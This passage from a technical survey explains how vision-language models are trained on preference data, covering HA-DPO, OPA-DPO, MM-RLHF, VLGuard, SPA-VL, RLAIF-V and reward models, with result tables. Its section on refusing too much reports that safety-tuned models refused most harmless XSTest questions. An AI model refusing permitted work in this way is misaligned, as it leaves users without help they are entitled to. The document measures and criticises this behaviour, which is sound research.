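Like the reward models mentioned earlier, a VLM trained on edited pairs can learn to recognize the editor's writing instead of the error.

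HA-DPO's third step is meant to prevent this. Without it, the rejected descriptions were in MiniGPT-4's style and the corrected ones partly in GPT-4's. Zhao and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 on pairs with and without this restyling and measured repetition by the share of four-word sequences in its output that were distinct. Before this training, the model scored 98%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it scored 90% after training on restyled pairs and 26% after training on the others, so most of its output in the second case was repetition. With $\beta$ at 1.0, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, the scores were 95% and 92%.

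Answers matched in style can still differ in length. In the published example with the skiers, GPT-4's first rephrasing of the rejected description has 83 words, and its first rephrasing of the chosen one has 38. POVID's corrupted boat caption has 107 words, and the original has 89. If most pairs are like these, the model may simply learn to write shorter answers.

A developer can check for this before training by comparing the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. They can also train a small text classifier to tell the two apart without the image. If it succeeds on new pairs, the texts contain cues that the VLM could also learn.

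### Why corrected answers can be hard to learn

Restyling replaces the model's own wording with GPT-4's in both answers. This is a drawback because a model learns little from DPO when it would almost never write the chosen answer. In a blog post, Microsoft Research gives this as the reason expert corrections work less well than expected.

Small edits reduce this problem. If a person changes one word and the model gave the correct word a 1% chance at that position, the corrected answer may be only about a hundred times less likely than the original. A full rewrite can be less likely by many orders of magnitude. Corrupting a correct answer creates the opposite problem, because the chosen answer is often familiar to the model from instruction tuning, but the rejected answer contains errors the model may never make.

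*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* retested the released HA-DPO and POVID versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and found little improvement. On AMBER, 34.7% of the base model's responses contained a hallucination, compared with 35.6% for HA-DPO and 34.3% for POVID. On Object HalBench, the rates were 55.7%, 54.0% and 50.7%. POVID's own evaluation had shown hallucination in captions falling by more than half, so its benefit seems to depend heavily on the test.

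The RLHF-V results also suggest that corrections work best on the model that made the errors. When Yu and colleagues applied their data and method to LLaVA, the share of answers with a hallucination fell by a relative 5.9%, compared with 26% for Muffin. This is weak evidence because the two models differ in other ways.

### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), the method in the retesting paper, makes the corrected answers likely before preference training begins. It has four steps:

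1. The model answers 4,800 questions about images. The questions come from RLAIF-V, an existing preference dataset, and the preferred answers there serve as reference answers.
2. GPT-4V receives the image, the model's answer and the reference answer. It scores each sentence from 1 to 4, labels any error as a mistake about the image or about language, and makes the smallest correction it can.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the corrected answers and the reference answers for two epochs, using LoRA adapters.
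4. The fine-tuned model becomes both the starting point and the reference model for four epochs of DPO. The model's original answers are the rejected ones, and both the corrected and the reference answers serve as chosen ones.

The final loss also includes anchors and an image comparison like mDPO's, with 30% of the pixels masked. Without the image comparison, the 7B model got stuck repeating itself in 15.7% of its AMBER responses, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

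To test their explanation, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to 200 heavily corrected answers. DPO without the fine-tuning step hardly changed their probability, while the full method raised it substantially. The researchers also used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token predictions on these answers had moved from the base model's. The average was 0.039 after DPO alone, 0.276 after fine-tuning alone and 0.371 after both, so most of the movement came from fine-tuning.

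| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER responses with a hallucination | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| DPO without fine-tuning | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |

DPO without fine-tuning still lowered the AMBER rate by 12 points, so the paper goes too far in calling effective learning from unlikely corrections "nearly impossible". The model probably learned from the rejected answers, which it had generated itself, even though the corrected answers remained unlikely. Fine-tuning without DPO lowered the rate by almost as much and slightly raised coverage. Using both steps worked far better than using either alone, and the 13B model showed the same pattern.

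Some of the final gain comes from the model being more cautious. Coverage fell by 3.7 points, and in the published examples the trained model leaves out real details, such as the trees around a field. Its accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because it answered yes less often. However, POPE's mislabeled questions also penalize cautious models. Its LLaVA-Bench score was almost unchanged, at 83.2 compared with 83.0.

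The paper emphasizes that OPA-DPO needed only 4,800 examples, while the previous best method, RLAIF-V, used 16,000. The RLAIF-V method reached 16.2% on AMBER and 16.0% on Object HalBench, with higher coverage, at 50.4%. But OPA-DPO's reference answers are the preferred answers from the RLAIF-V dataset, so its smaller dataset depends partly on work already done for the larger one.

### Errors in the corrections

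Any correction can introduce a new error. The OPA-DPO researchers acknowledge that GPT-4V's feedback contains hallucinations, including in their own published example. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* also warns that existing annotation methods add hallucinations to the training samples. It proposes using a classifier to check that sampled answers are free of hallucinations before training on them as chosen answers.

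A correction can also be true but too detailed for the student, a problem that Chen, Yang and colleagues describe in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. In RLHF-V, for example, the researchers fine-tuned their finished model on 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned about 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of its answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above the rate before any RLHF-V training.

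OPA-DPO's fine-tuning on GPT-4V's corrections did not have this effect. One likely reason is that GPT-4V had to keep as much of the model's answer as possible, so most of the text described things the model had already mentioned. GPT-4V was also allowed to add missing information when necessary, and in the published example it added a sentence about a Christmas tree and other decorations that the model had not mentioned. A developer who wants to avoid teaching the model to guess could remove such additions and keep only the corrections.

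## Collecting human judgements and safety examples

Writing a correction takes more effort than choosing between two finished answers. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) paid $3,000 for 10,000 such choices. They used them to train LLaVA-RLHF, which Yu and colleagues identify in their survey as the first VLM trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Later projects also asked people for scores, rankings and written reasons, and some collected separate judgments about safety.

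### Comparisons by crowdworkers

The researchers took 10,000 conversations from LLaVA-Instruct and had their instruction-tuned model write new versions of the last answer. Crowdworkers saw the image, the conversation and two answers, and chose the answer with fewer hallucinations. If the two tied, they chose the more helpful one. Without this order, a detailed, friendly answer could win despite containing a hallucination.

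A reward model was trained to predict these choices and then scored the VLM's answers during reinforcement learning. In early experiments it often missed hallucinations, because it was built from the same instruction-tuned model as the VLM and shared its weakness in connecting text with images. Sun and colleagues therefore gave it written facts about each image, such as the five human captions that come with a COCO photograph. For the beach photograph, a caption about women playing soccer would show that the answer "volleyball" was wrong, even if the reward model could not recognize the ball.

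They also deducted points for wrong answers to questions with known answers. They deducted points for length too, because RLHF made answers longer, and longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

| Training of the 7B model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 | 82.7 |
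| RLHF, 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, 13B reward model with facts | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 | 81.5 |

The larger reward model brought most of the gain in helpfulness on LLaVA-Bench, but the MMHal-Bench score rose only when the reward model was given the facts. The paper presents the deductions as part of the same method, so the captions may not account for all of that increase. The increase is also small, at 0.3 points on a scale of 0 to 6, and the method needs reliable text about every image it scores.

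A trained model can still give a helpful answer at the expense of caution, as one published example shows. Given a photograph of an airport with the sign "Welcome to Houston, Texas", the model names George Bush Intercontinental Airport. Houston has more than one airport, and the reference answer identifies only the city. The paper presents the model's longer answer as an improvement.

Sun and colleagues also used their reward model to filter LLaVA's instruction data, but this barely changed any score. One reason they suggest is that filtering removes bad answers without teaching the model to avoid them. Yu and colleagues later reported better results from RLHF-V's much smaller set of human corrections.

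### The MM-RLHF procedure

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, built a much larger human-labeled dataset that covers images, video and safety. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect over 10 million image questions from existing datasets, splitting longer conversations into single turns. Video and safety questions come from separate sources.
2. Sort the image questions into three types: multiple choice, long (GPT-4o's answer exceeds 128 characters) and short. The original mixture was 84% short, 12% long and 4% multiple choice. Set the target ratio of short to long to multiple choice at 5:4:1.
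3. Convert the images into vectors with CLIP, an image encoder, and group them into 100 clusters. Draw questions at random from each cluster until the target ratio is met.
4. Have four strong models answer each image or safety question: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B. Three models answer each video question.
5. Ask annotators to rate each answer on five-level scales for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and to note their reasons.
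6. Ask them to rank all the answers to a question and explain the ranking.
7. Resolve ties. If the answers are equally poor, an annotator writes a correct one. If they are equally good, an annotator makes a worse version by inserting an error.

This left 29,997 questions: 12,063 short, 9,575 long, 2,125 multiple choice, 4,235 about video and 1,999 about safety. The clustering prevents common kinds of picture from dominating the set. The researchers kept repeated questions because the same question can require a different answer for a different image.

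The rule for poor answers adds a correct answer, which ranking alone cannot provide. The rule for good answers creates a corrupted pair and, as is usual with such pairs, the edit may leave a recognizable trace.

### What the labels cost

More than 50 annotators worked for two months, and eight specialists in multimodal research supported them. Low-quality samples went back for new labels.

Four ranked answers to a question give six possible pairs, and three answers give three pairs. The 25,762 image and safety questions, with four answers each, could therefore yield 154,572 pairs, and the video questions, with three each, another 12,705, for a total of about 167,000. The dataset has over 120,000 pairs, and ties probably explain most of the difference.

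Ranking is an efficient way to collect preference pairs, since one careful reading of four answers can produce six pairs. But the pairs are not independent judgments. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C, and one misplaced answer can affect three pairs.

MM-RLHF reports an average of over 8 minutes for each long question. At that rate, the 9,575 long questions alone took at least 1,277 hours, or about 160 eight-hour days. Its appendix gives an average of 6 minutes, which would reduce the total to about 960 hours. Neither total includes the other 20,000 questions, the specialists' checks or the repeated work. The survey by Yu and colleagues, which shares several authors with MM-RLHF, calls the cost of annotation a persistent problem.

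### What training on MM-RLHF changed

Zhang and colleagues trained three models with a variant of DPO that uses every pair of differently ranked answers. A reward model trained on the same human labels gives more weight to pairs with a clear difference in quality. These are some of the results for the largest model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation: WildVision win rate | 15.2% | 37.2% |
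| Reading text: OCRBench | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| Mathematics: MathVerse | 16.4% | 18.5% |
| Detailed real-world images: MME-RealWorld, English | 48.4% | 47.0% |
| POPE, adversarial questions | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Descriptions with an invented object | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| MMHal-Bench score | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Unsafe responses, average of six tests | 40.2% | 13.9% |

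The model became much better at conversation, but it hallucinated about as often as before. Its MMHal-Bench score rose by 0.86 points, but 37 of its 96 answers still counted as hallucinated, so the gain probably came from more informative answers. One plausible reason hallucination hardly changed is that the pairs are off-policy, meaning their answers came from other, mostly much larger models.

Scores on detailed real-world images fell slightly. The researchers suggest this is because the dataset has too few high-resolution pictures, since they selected images by similarity and ignored resolution.

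The paper says that unsafe behavior fell by at least half, but this is true only of the 7B model. For the two smaller models, the average across the six tests fell from 65.4% to 47.1% for one and from 46.6% to 38.9% for the other. Two-thirds of the 7B model's improvement came from two tests, both taken from VLGuard, a safety dataset that also supplied training questions. On the other four tests, the 7B model's average still fell by half, from 25.2% to 12.1%, although its result on one of them got slightly worse.

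None of the safety tests counts refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would look very safe. The 7B model's accuracy at identifying dangerous objects and risks in images also fell from 82% to 76%.

The ablations used a fifth of the data. Ordinary DPO improved most scores, especially for conversation and reading text, so the dataset helped even without the special weighting. The weighting improved scores further when the separate reward model set the weights, but not when they were based on the model's own log-ratios.

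In another experiment, the 7B model wrote eight answers to each question and a reward model ranked them. Training on pairs of these ranked answers helped much less than training on the human-labeled set. However, the human-labeled set also contained answers from stronger models, so the comparison does not show how much the human judgments contributed.

### Did the comparisons need people?

Zhang and colleagues justify the expense by arguing that even GPT-4o is much worse than people at comparing answers. They tested this on 170 pairs from their dataset, using ten questions of each type. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 74% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

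GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 95% of the pairs from long questions and ordered every pair correctly for nine of the ten questions. It did worst on short answers, at 56%. These results do not fit well with their argument that models struggle most with long answers, where small errors are easy to miss. If this small sample is representative, GPT-4o could have labeled the most expensive questions, leaving the quicker ones to people.

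Some individual cases are better evidence for human annotation. In one, a geometry problem asks for the length of a side without giving enough information to calculate it. Two models attempted the calculation anyway, and GPT-4o ranked one of their wrong answers first, while the annotators recognized that the problem had no solution. Flawed questions like this are common in model-written data.

The test also treats the annotators' choices as correct, so it cannot show how often people make mistakes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its 74% is weak evidence about judges in late 2026. An and colleagues describe a general shift from human feedback to AI-assisted feedback, but lower cost could drive that shift even without better accuracy. A developer could test a current judge on a few hundred human-labeled pairs and pay people to label only the types of question the judge handles badly.

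### Labeling the image and the question together

Safety data need different labels, because the best response to a harmful request may be a refusal. Visual instruction tuning can weaken a language model's tendency to refuse. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found that the language model Vicuna-7B answered 9.5% of the unsafe questions in a text-only test, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is built on it, answered 26.5%. They used an automatic filter to find 247 unsafe examples in LLaVA's training data. After they removed these examples and retrained the model, it still answered 22.5% of the questions.

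They built VLGuard to restore refusals. Either the picture or the request can make a VLM's input harmful, so GPT-4V first judged the image and then wrote examples to match:

| Image | Question | Training answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Ordinary question | Helpful answer |
| Harmless | Harmful request | Refusal |
| Harmful | One question about the image | Explanation of why the image is harmful |

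For the beach photograph, the ordinary question could be what the women are playing, and the harmful request could be to write abuse about them. Because the image is the same in both examples, the model has to base its decision on the request. The training set has 1,023 harmless images with two examples each and 977 harmful images with one each, or about 3,000 examples in total.

The third row lacks this contrast because every harmful image comes with an explanation of the harm. The model may learn to warn about every harmful image, even when a moderator needs a plain description.

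Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples took less than an hour on two A100 processors. The model then answered 0.9% of harmful requests about harmless images, down from 87.5%. With text-only safety data in place of VLGuard, it still answered 85.1% of them, so learning to refuse harmful text did not teach the model to refuse harmful requests about images.

VLGuard contains single answers for instruction tuning, while *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 100,788 preference examples built with an automated pipeline. The researchers searched a web collection for images related to 53 kinds of harm, had Gemini write three questions or statements about each image and collected answers from 12 models. A classifier sorted the answers by safety, and the researchers paired answers from different groups. GPT-4V then chose the better answer in each pair, judging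 harmlessness and helpfulness together. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time.

Even among the chosen answers, the classifier rated 11.7% as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones. So in at least 46% of the pairs both answers were rated safe, and the choice between them must depend on helpfulness or the degree of caution.

People agreed with GPT-4V on 94% to 98% of sampled SPA-VL pairs, compared with 72% for GPT-4o on MM-RLHF's safety pairs. The sample sizes and judge models differ, but how the answers were chosen probably matters too. SPA-VL paired answers with different safety ratings, whereas MM-RLHF's answers all came from strong models and may have differed less.

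The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on different amounts of this data. Each of the two tests has 265 questions:

| Preference pairs | Unsafe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 43.4% | 24.1 |
| 1,000 | 26.0% | 35.7 |
| 5,000 | 1.9% | 42.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 40.9 |
| 30,000 | 0.0% | 45.7 |
| 90,000 | 0.8% | 50.6 |

On this test, 5,000 pairs removed nearly all unsafe responses, and more data mainly improved helpfulness. But the chosen answers are about a fifth longer than the rejected ones, so part of the gain in helpfulness scores may reflect a judge's preference for longer answers.

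The pairs also need answers from a variety of models. Training on about 10,000 pairs gave an average attack success rate of 9.7% on MM-SafetyBench, a public test of harmful image-question combinations, when the answers came from only the three safest models. The rate was 6.7% with answers from only the five least safe models and 2.5% with answers from all 12.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and safety

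A bare refusal may be safer than a detailed answer but less helpful, and a single ranking hides this conflict. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety. It also grades the severity of harmful answers as minor, moderate or severe.

Their safety scale runs from −3 to +3. A refusal without guidance gets 0 or 1, while one that gives a clear warning and advice gets 2 or 3. When describing these labels, the paper cites earlier evidence that GPT-4o matches human annotators in accuracy and consistency, which is nearly the opposite of MM-RLHF's conclusion.

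The researchers also checked whether their images affected the safety of responses. Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe responses to 3.6% of their prompts without the images and 27.6% with them. For SPA-VL, the figures were 4.0% and 10.8%, so its images add less to the danger of the requests.

Two models learn from the two sets of labels. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a cost model scores harm. Reinforcement learning then solves

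$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ the average cost and $\lambda$ the weight on safety. While the cost is above a set limit, $\lambda$ rises and harmful answers lose more points. Once the cost falls below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and training concentrates on helpfulness again. An upper bound on $\lambda$ keeps training from collapsing. With a fixed $\lambda$, the results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish.

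Training on only helpfulness or only safety labels made the model worse at the other. After DPO on helpfulness labels alone, LLaVA-1.5-7B won only 23.5% of safety comparisons against its original version, as judged by GPT-4o. When trained on both signals, it won 57.9% of the safety comparisons and 77.0% of the helpfulness comparisons. After reinforcement learning on safety alone, it won 95.7% of the safety comparisons, so the balanced method gave up much of the possible safety gain.

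Safety labels were also harder to learn from. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model predicted 82.2% of helpfulness preferences correctly, while the cost model predicted only 54.5% of safety preferences correctly, little better than chance. The cost model needed 15,000 pairs to reach 79.3%.

### Refusing too much

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may start refusing harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal or exaggerated safety. Zong and colleagues measured it with XSTest, a text-only test whose 250 safe questions resemble dangerous ones. For example, one asks how to "kill" a Python process, which just means stopping a computer program. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard with and without ordinary examples:

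| Training data added | Safe questions answered | Unsafe questions answered | Average on visual tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 26.5% | 61.4 |
| VLGuard only | 41.6% | 0.0% | 61.6 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 LLaVA examples | 80.8% | 6.0% | 62.8 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 text-only examples | 81.1% | 8.5% | 61.5 |

After training on VLGuard alone, the model refused most of the safe questions, but its average score on ordinary visual tests did not fall. Those tests contain few questions that sound dangerous, so a developer who looked only at them would have missed the problem. Adding ordinary examples to the training data led the model to answer most of the safe questions it had begun refusing, but also to give a few more unsafe answers. The model trained on both still refused about 26 more of the 250 safe questions than the original LLaVA, although it answered more of them than Vicuna, which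 answered 74%.

XSTest has no images, so it can't show whether a model refuses harmless questions about a medical photograph or a picture of a knife in a kitchen. Testing for that requires safe questions about sensitive-looking images.

The severity grades in Ji and colleagues' data offer another way to reduce false alarms. Ji and colleagues trained a separate filter to flag harmful content. When trained only on safe and unsafe labels, the filter wrongly flagged 47% of safe cases, compared with 20% when it was also trained on the grades.

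The ordinary examples may also need to resemble the model's original training data. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) combined VLGuard with 5,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's instruction data. LLaVA-1.5-7B stayed as helpful as before, which the paper attributes to the match between these examples and the model's original training data. InternVL2-8B, a model from a different family, became overdefensive and noticeably less helpful.

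## Scoring answers with an external model

GPT-4V chose the better answer in each of SPA-VL's preference pairs, a task that people had done for earlier datasets. The main reason to use a model is cost. Sun and colleagues paid about 30 cents for each human comparison, while a model can score several answers for less than a cent. The scorer only has to recognize a better answer, which can be easier than writing one. But a single scorer repeats the same mistakes across the dataset, and the trained model can learn them.

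### One strong judge, many models

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, had GPT-4V rate answers from 12 models. Their first version, *Silkie* (2023), had about 80,000 instructions, and the final one has 82,400. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take instructions and images from existing datasets. They cover conversation, documents, medical images and attempts to elicit harmful answers.
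2. For each instruction, draw at least four models at random from the pool, which ranges from small open models to GPT-4V, and collect their answers.
3. Send GPT-4V the image, the instruction and four answers in one request. It rates each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and explains its ratings.
4. Average the three ratings. In each pair, the answer with the higher average becomes the chosen one. Discard ties.

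This gave 399,400 pairs. The reported cost is $0.004 per instruction, or about $330 for the whole dataset.

On 200 sampled pairs, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. On 200 pairs from the safety questions, GPT-4V agreed with people 71% of the time, and people agreed with each other 69% of the time. GPT-4V was therefore about as reliable as one more annotator, though it may have made different kinds of errors. In some of the disagreements, it had misread the image.

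DPO on these pairs improved Qwen-VL-Chat, an open 7B model, on all six tests. Its MM-Vet score rose from 45.7 to 49.9 and its MMHal-Bench score from 2.89 to 3.02. Some of this gain could come from imitating GPT-4V, whose answers are often the chosen ones. Fine-tuning on GPT-4V's answers alone did slightly better on MM-Vet, at 50.7, but lowered scores on two tests of mathematics and expert knowledge, where DPO raised them. Always choosing GPT-4V's answer in DPO, regardless of the ratings, raised MM-Vet only to 45.9, so the ratings added something beyond a preference for GPT-4V's answers.

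Amirloo and colleagues got more mixed results with the stronger LLaVA-1.6-7B. Training on all of VLFeedback raised its LLaVA-Bench score from 80.9 to 90.8 but lowered its POPE score from 86.4 to 81.8. They then took 5,000 examples, kept the top-rated answers as the chosen responses, and had GPT-4 insert errors into copies to make the rejected responses. Training on these pairs instead of 5,000 ordinary VLFeedback pairs raised MMHalBench-Vision from 3.00 to 3.33 and LLaVA-Bench from 83.1 to 86.7, but lowered MM-Vet from 43.2 to 38.0.

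In a further test with corrupted answers, the chosen answers came from only one source. Top-rated answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one being trained, worked about as well as GPT-4V's. This suggests that a judge can help find good answers even when no strong model wrote them.

### Checking one claim at a time

Open models are often poor at rating a whole answer. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, made the task easier by splitting each answer into short factual claims. Suppose a model describes the beach photograph like this: "Some women are playing volleyball on a beach. Behind them, men are playing volleyball beside a lifeguard tower. It looks like a perfect day." A small language model extracts the claims, leaves out the opinion about the day and turns each claim into a yes/no question. An open VLM, called the labeler, then answers each question while looking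 at the image. The probabilities here are invented for illustration:

| Question | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there women on a beach? | 0.97 | 0.02 | Accepted |
| Are the women playing volleyball? | 0.35 | 0.61 | Rejected |
| Are men playing volleyball? | 0.92 | 0.06 | Accepted |
| Is there a lifeguard tower? | 0.18 | 0.79 | Rejected |

An answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims, so this one gets −2. If another answer says that women are playing soccer while men play volleyball, and the labeler accepts every claim, that answer scores 0 and becomes the chosen answer. The method keeps at most two such pairs per question.

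Both answers come from the model in training, sampled with the same prompt and settings but different random seeds, so they tend to share a style. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced the chosen answers with human-corrected ones from RLHF-V. With this change, 25.7% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench descriptions included an invented object, compared with 10.1% when both answers came from the model itself. The human-corrected answers were more accurate, but they were corrections of text written by other models.

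The score is minus the number of errors, regardless of how many claims the answer makes. An answer with two errors in ten claims scores −2, and one with a single error in two claims scores −1, so the shorter answer is preferred. Scoring by percentage would reverse this, because 20% of the longer answer's claims are wrong, compared with 50% of the shorter one's. People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs based on counts and 83.3% of those based on percentages.

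Counting has its own weakness, since an answer that says only "This is a beach" also scores 0. To limit this, the researchers discard pairs with very short chosen answers until the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers differ by less than one word. Describing more of the picture still does not improve an answer's score.

In a comparison using the same amount of training data, splitting the answers made a large difference:

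| How the pairs were scored | Human agreement | Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| OmniLMM-12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% |

The rate was 54.5% before training, so scoring whole answers with the open model barely helped. The agreement figures are less certain. Those for the first three methods match 29, 20 and 27 out of 30, so the samples may have been tiny. They also count a pair as correct if people consider the two answers equally good, which inflates them relative to VLFeedback's 76%.

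The full method ran for four rounds of 4,000 questions, with new answers from the updated model each time. It lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 10.5%, although the OPA-DPO paper reported 16.0% for RLAIF-V. In a human check of 146 answers, the share with any hallucination fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. Scoring with a model saves annotators' wages, but collecting the data took 48 hours on eight A100 processors, compared with 6 hours for training. The method also works when the model being trained labels its own answers.

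Splitting an answer into claims does not expose an error if the labeler accepts false claims that fit the scene, as the models in Fang and colleagues' tests often did.

### Image-text similarity

CLIP needs even less compute to score answers. It turns images and short texts into vectors, with similar vectors for matching pairs. In *CLIP-DPO*, Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024) had small VLMs write several captions for each image and ranked them by the cosine similarity between the text and image vectors. A language model also used the captions to write questions with right and wrong answers.

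Filtering by CLIP score requires care because the score depends on more than accuracy. Images of text score higher than other images, so the researchers used fewer of them. They removed long captions because CLIP was trained mostly on short ones. They also dropped questions that had little to do with the image. "What is the central focus of the image?" scored 15.0 and failed the filter, while a question about the type of market in the picture scored 26.7 and passed.

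One test of CLIP as a judge used GPT-4 to add errors to 1,000 good captions, then kept the cases where LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the false caption a higher probability than the true one. There were 61 cases with an added object, 76 with a wrong attribute and 119 with a wrong relationship. CLIP scored the true caption higher in 83% of the added-object cases, but in only 59% of the cases for another error type, where guessing would give 50%. At 59%, about two in five preference pairs would have their labels reversed.

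These cases were chosen to be hard, and Ouali and colleagues report that the method reduced hallucination more than HA-DPO did. But in one of their published pairs, the preferred caption describes an Apple computer and a laptop on a desk, while the rejected one describes a laptop and a desktop computer on a desk, which is probably the same scene. Many VLMs, including LLaVA, also use CLIP's image encoder, so the scorer may miss the same visual details as the model it is supposed to correct.

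### Reward models that rank and then score

A reward model learns to evaluate from many examples. LLaVA-Critic, an open model for judging answers about images, came with 73,000 training examples that compare two answers and 40,000 that score one. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) combines 50,000 of these examples with data about videos and generated images, for a total of about 236,000. The resulting model, UnifiedReward, can both compare and score.

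To make a preference pair, the VLM in training writes ten answers to a question. UnifiedReward groups them into five pairs, picks a winner in each, and then scores all ten answers. The highest-scoring of the five winners becomes the chosen answer, and the lowest-scoring of the five losers becomes the rejected one. Wang and colleagues found that combining comparison and scoring worked better than using either alone, but they tested this only for image generation.

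They compared UnifiedReward with LLaVA-Critic by using each to make DPO pairs for LLaVA-OneVision-7B from the same images and questions:

| Test | Before DPO | LLaVA-Critic's pairs | UnifiedReward's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 90.3 | 100.3 | 101.4 |
| MMHal-Bench | 3.19 | 3.91 | 4.01 |
| MathVista | 62.6 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
| DocVQA | 87.2 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| TextVQA | 80.1 | 79.2 | 79.5 |

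Both reward models greatly improved open-ended answers, and the difference between them was small. Neither did much for tests with short, checkable answers.

### Writing a critique before giving a score

A single score doesn't show why an answer was preferred. The annotators of MM-RLHF wrote down their reasons, and Zhang and colleagues used these notes to train a reward model that critiques an answer before scoring it. The model has one output for the critique and another for the score, which is based on the question, the answer and the critique. The loss adds the usual reward-model loss on the scores to the instruction-tuning loss on the text of the critiques. The scorer is trained with critiques based on the human notes, but in use it relies on critiques the model writes.

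The notes were accurate but short, so GPT-4o expanded them under instructions not to add new claims. On the 170 human-labeled pairs described earlier, the results were:

| Scorer | Pairs ordered correctly | Questions with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic, comparing pairs | 35% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 50% |
| Reward model without critiques | 75% | 50% |
| With critiques learned from the original notes | 79% | 57% |
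| With critiques learned from the expanded notes | 85% | 67% |
| Given the human notes when scoring | 93% | 87% |

The last row suggests that better critiques would improve the scores, though a human note may simply reveal which answer the annotator preferred. Critiques raised accuracy on long-answer questions from 70% to 100% but lowered it on short-answer questions from 79% to 71%. Both changes are uncertain because there were only ten questions of each type.

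LLaVA-Critic did worse than guessing. It did best on long answers, at 54%, and got only 23% of the multiple-choice pairs right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to conversations and photographs of everyday scenes.

The MM-RLHF reward model also sets how strongly each human-labeled pair affects DPO. If $\delta$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, the usual constant $\beta$ becomes

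$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_{\mathrm{ori}}\big(1 + w\,(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

where $\beta_{\mathrm{ori}}$ is the ordinary value, $w$ limits the increase and $k$ sets how quickly it grows. Suppose $\beta_{\mathrm{ori}}$ is 0.1 and both $w$ and $k$ are 0.5. A close pair with a margin of 0.2 gets a $\beta$ of 0.105, and a clear pair with a margin of 4 gets 0.143. The value never falls below $\beta_{\mathrm{ori}}$, even if the reward model prefers the answer that people rejected. People decide which answer is better, and the reward model only adjusts the weight.

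The clear pair's update starts about 37% larger than the close pair's. But a higher $\beta$ also makes the update shrink faster as the model learns the pair. In this example, the advantage disappears once the log-ratios of the two answers differ by about 10, so the weighting matters most early in training.

### When a reward model meets another dataset

LLaVA-Critic's failure on unfamiliar questions is not an isolated case. Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models based on LLaVA-1.5-7B on three datasets and tested each on held-out pairs from all three. They also tested LLaVA-1.6-34B as a judge, using only a prompt:

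| Scorer | POVID pairs | RLHF-V pairs | VLFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on POVID | 99% | 24% | 56% |
| Trained on RLHF-V | 12% | 86% | 52% |
| Trained on VLFeedback | 61% | 54% | 81% |
| Prompted LLaVA-1.6-34B | 99% | 94% | 91% |

The reward model scored 24%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned a consistent pattern and applied it in the wrong direction. This is probably because the edited answers are the rejected ones in POVID but the chosen ones in RLHF-V. A reward model that learns to prefer unedited text will get nearly every POVID pair right and most RLHF-V pairs wrong, and one that learns to prefer edited text will do the reverse.

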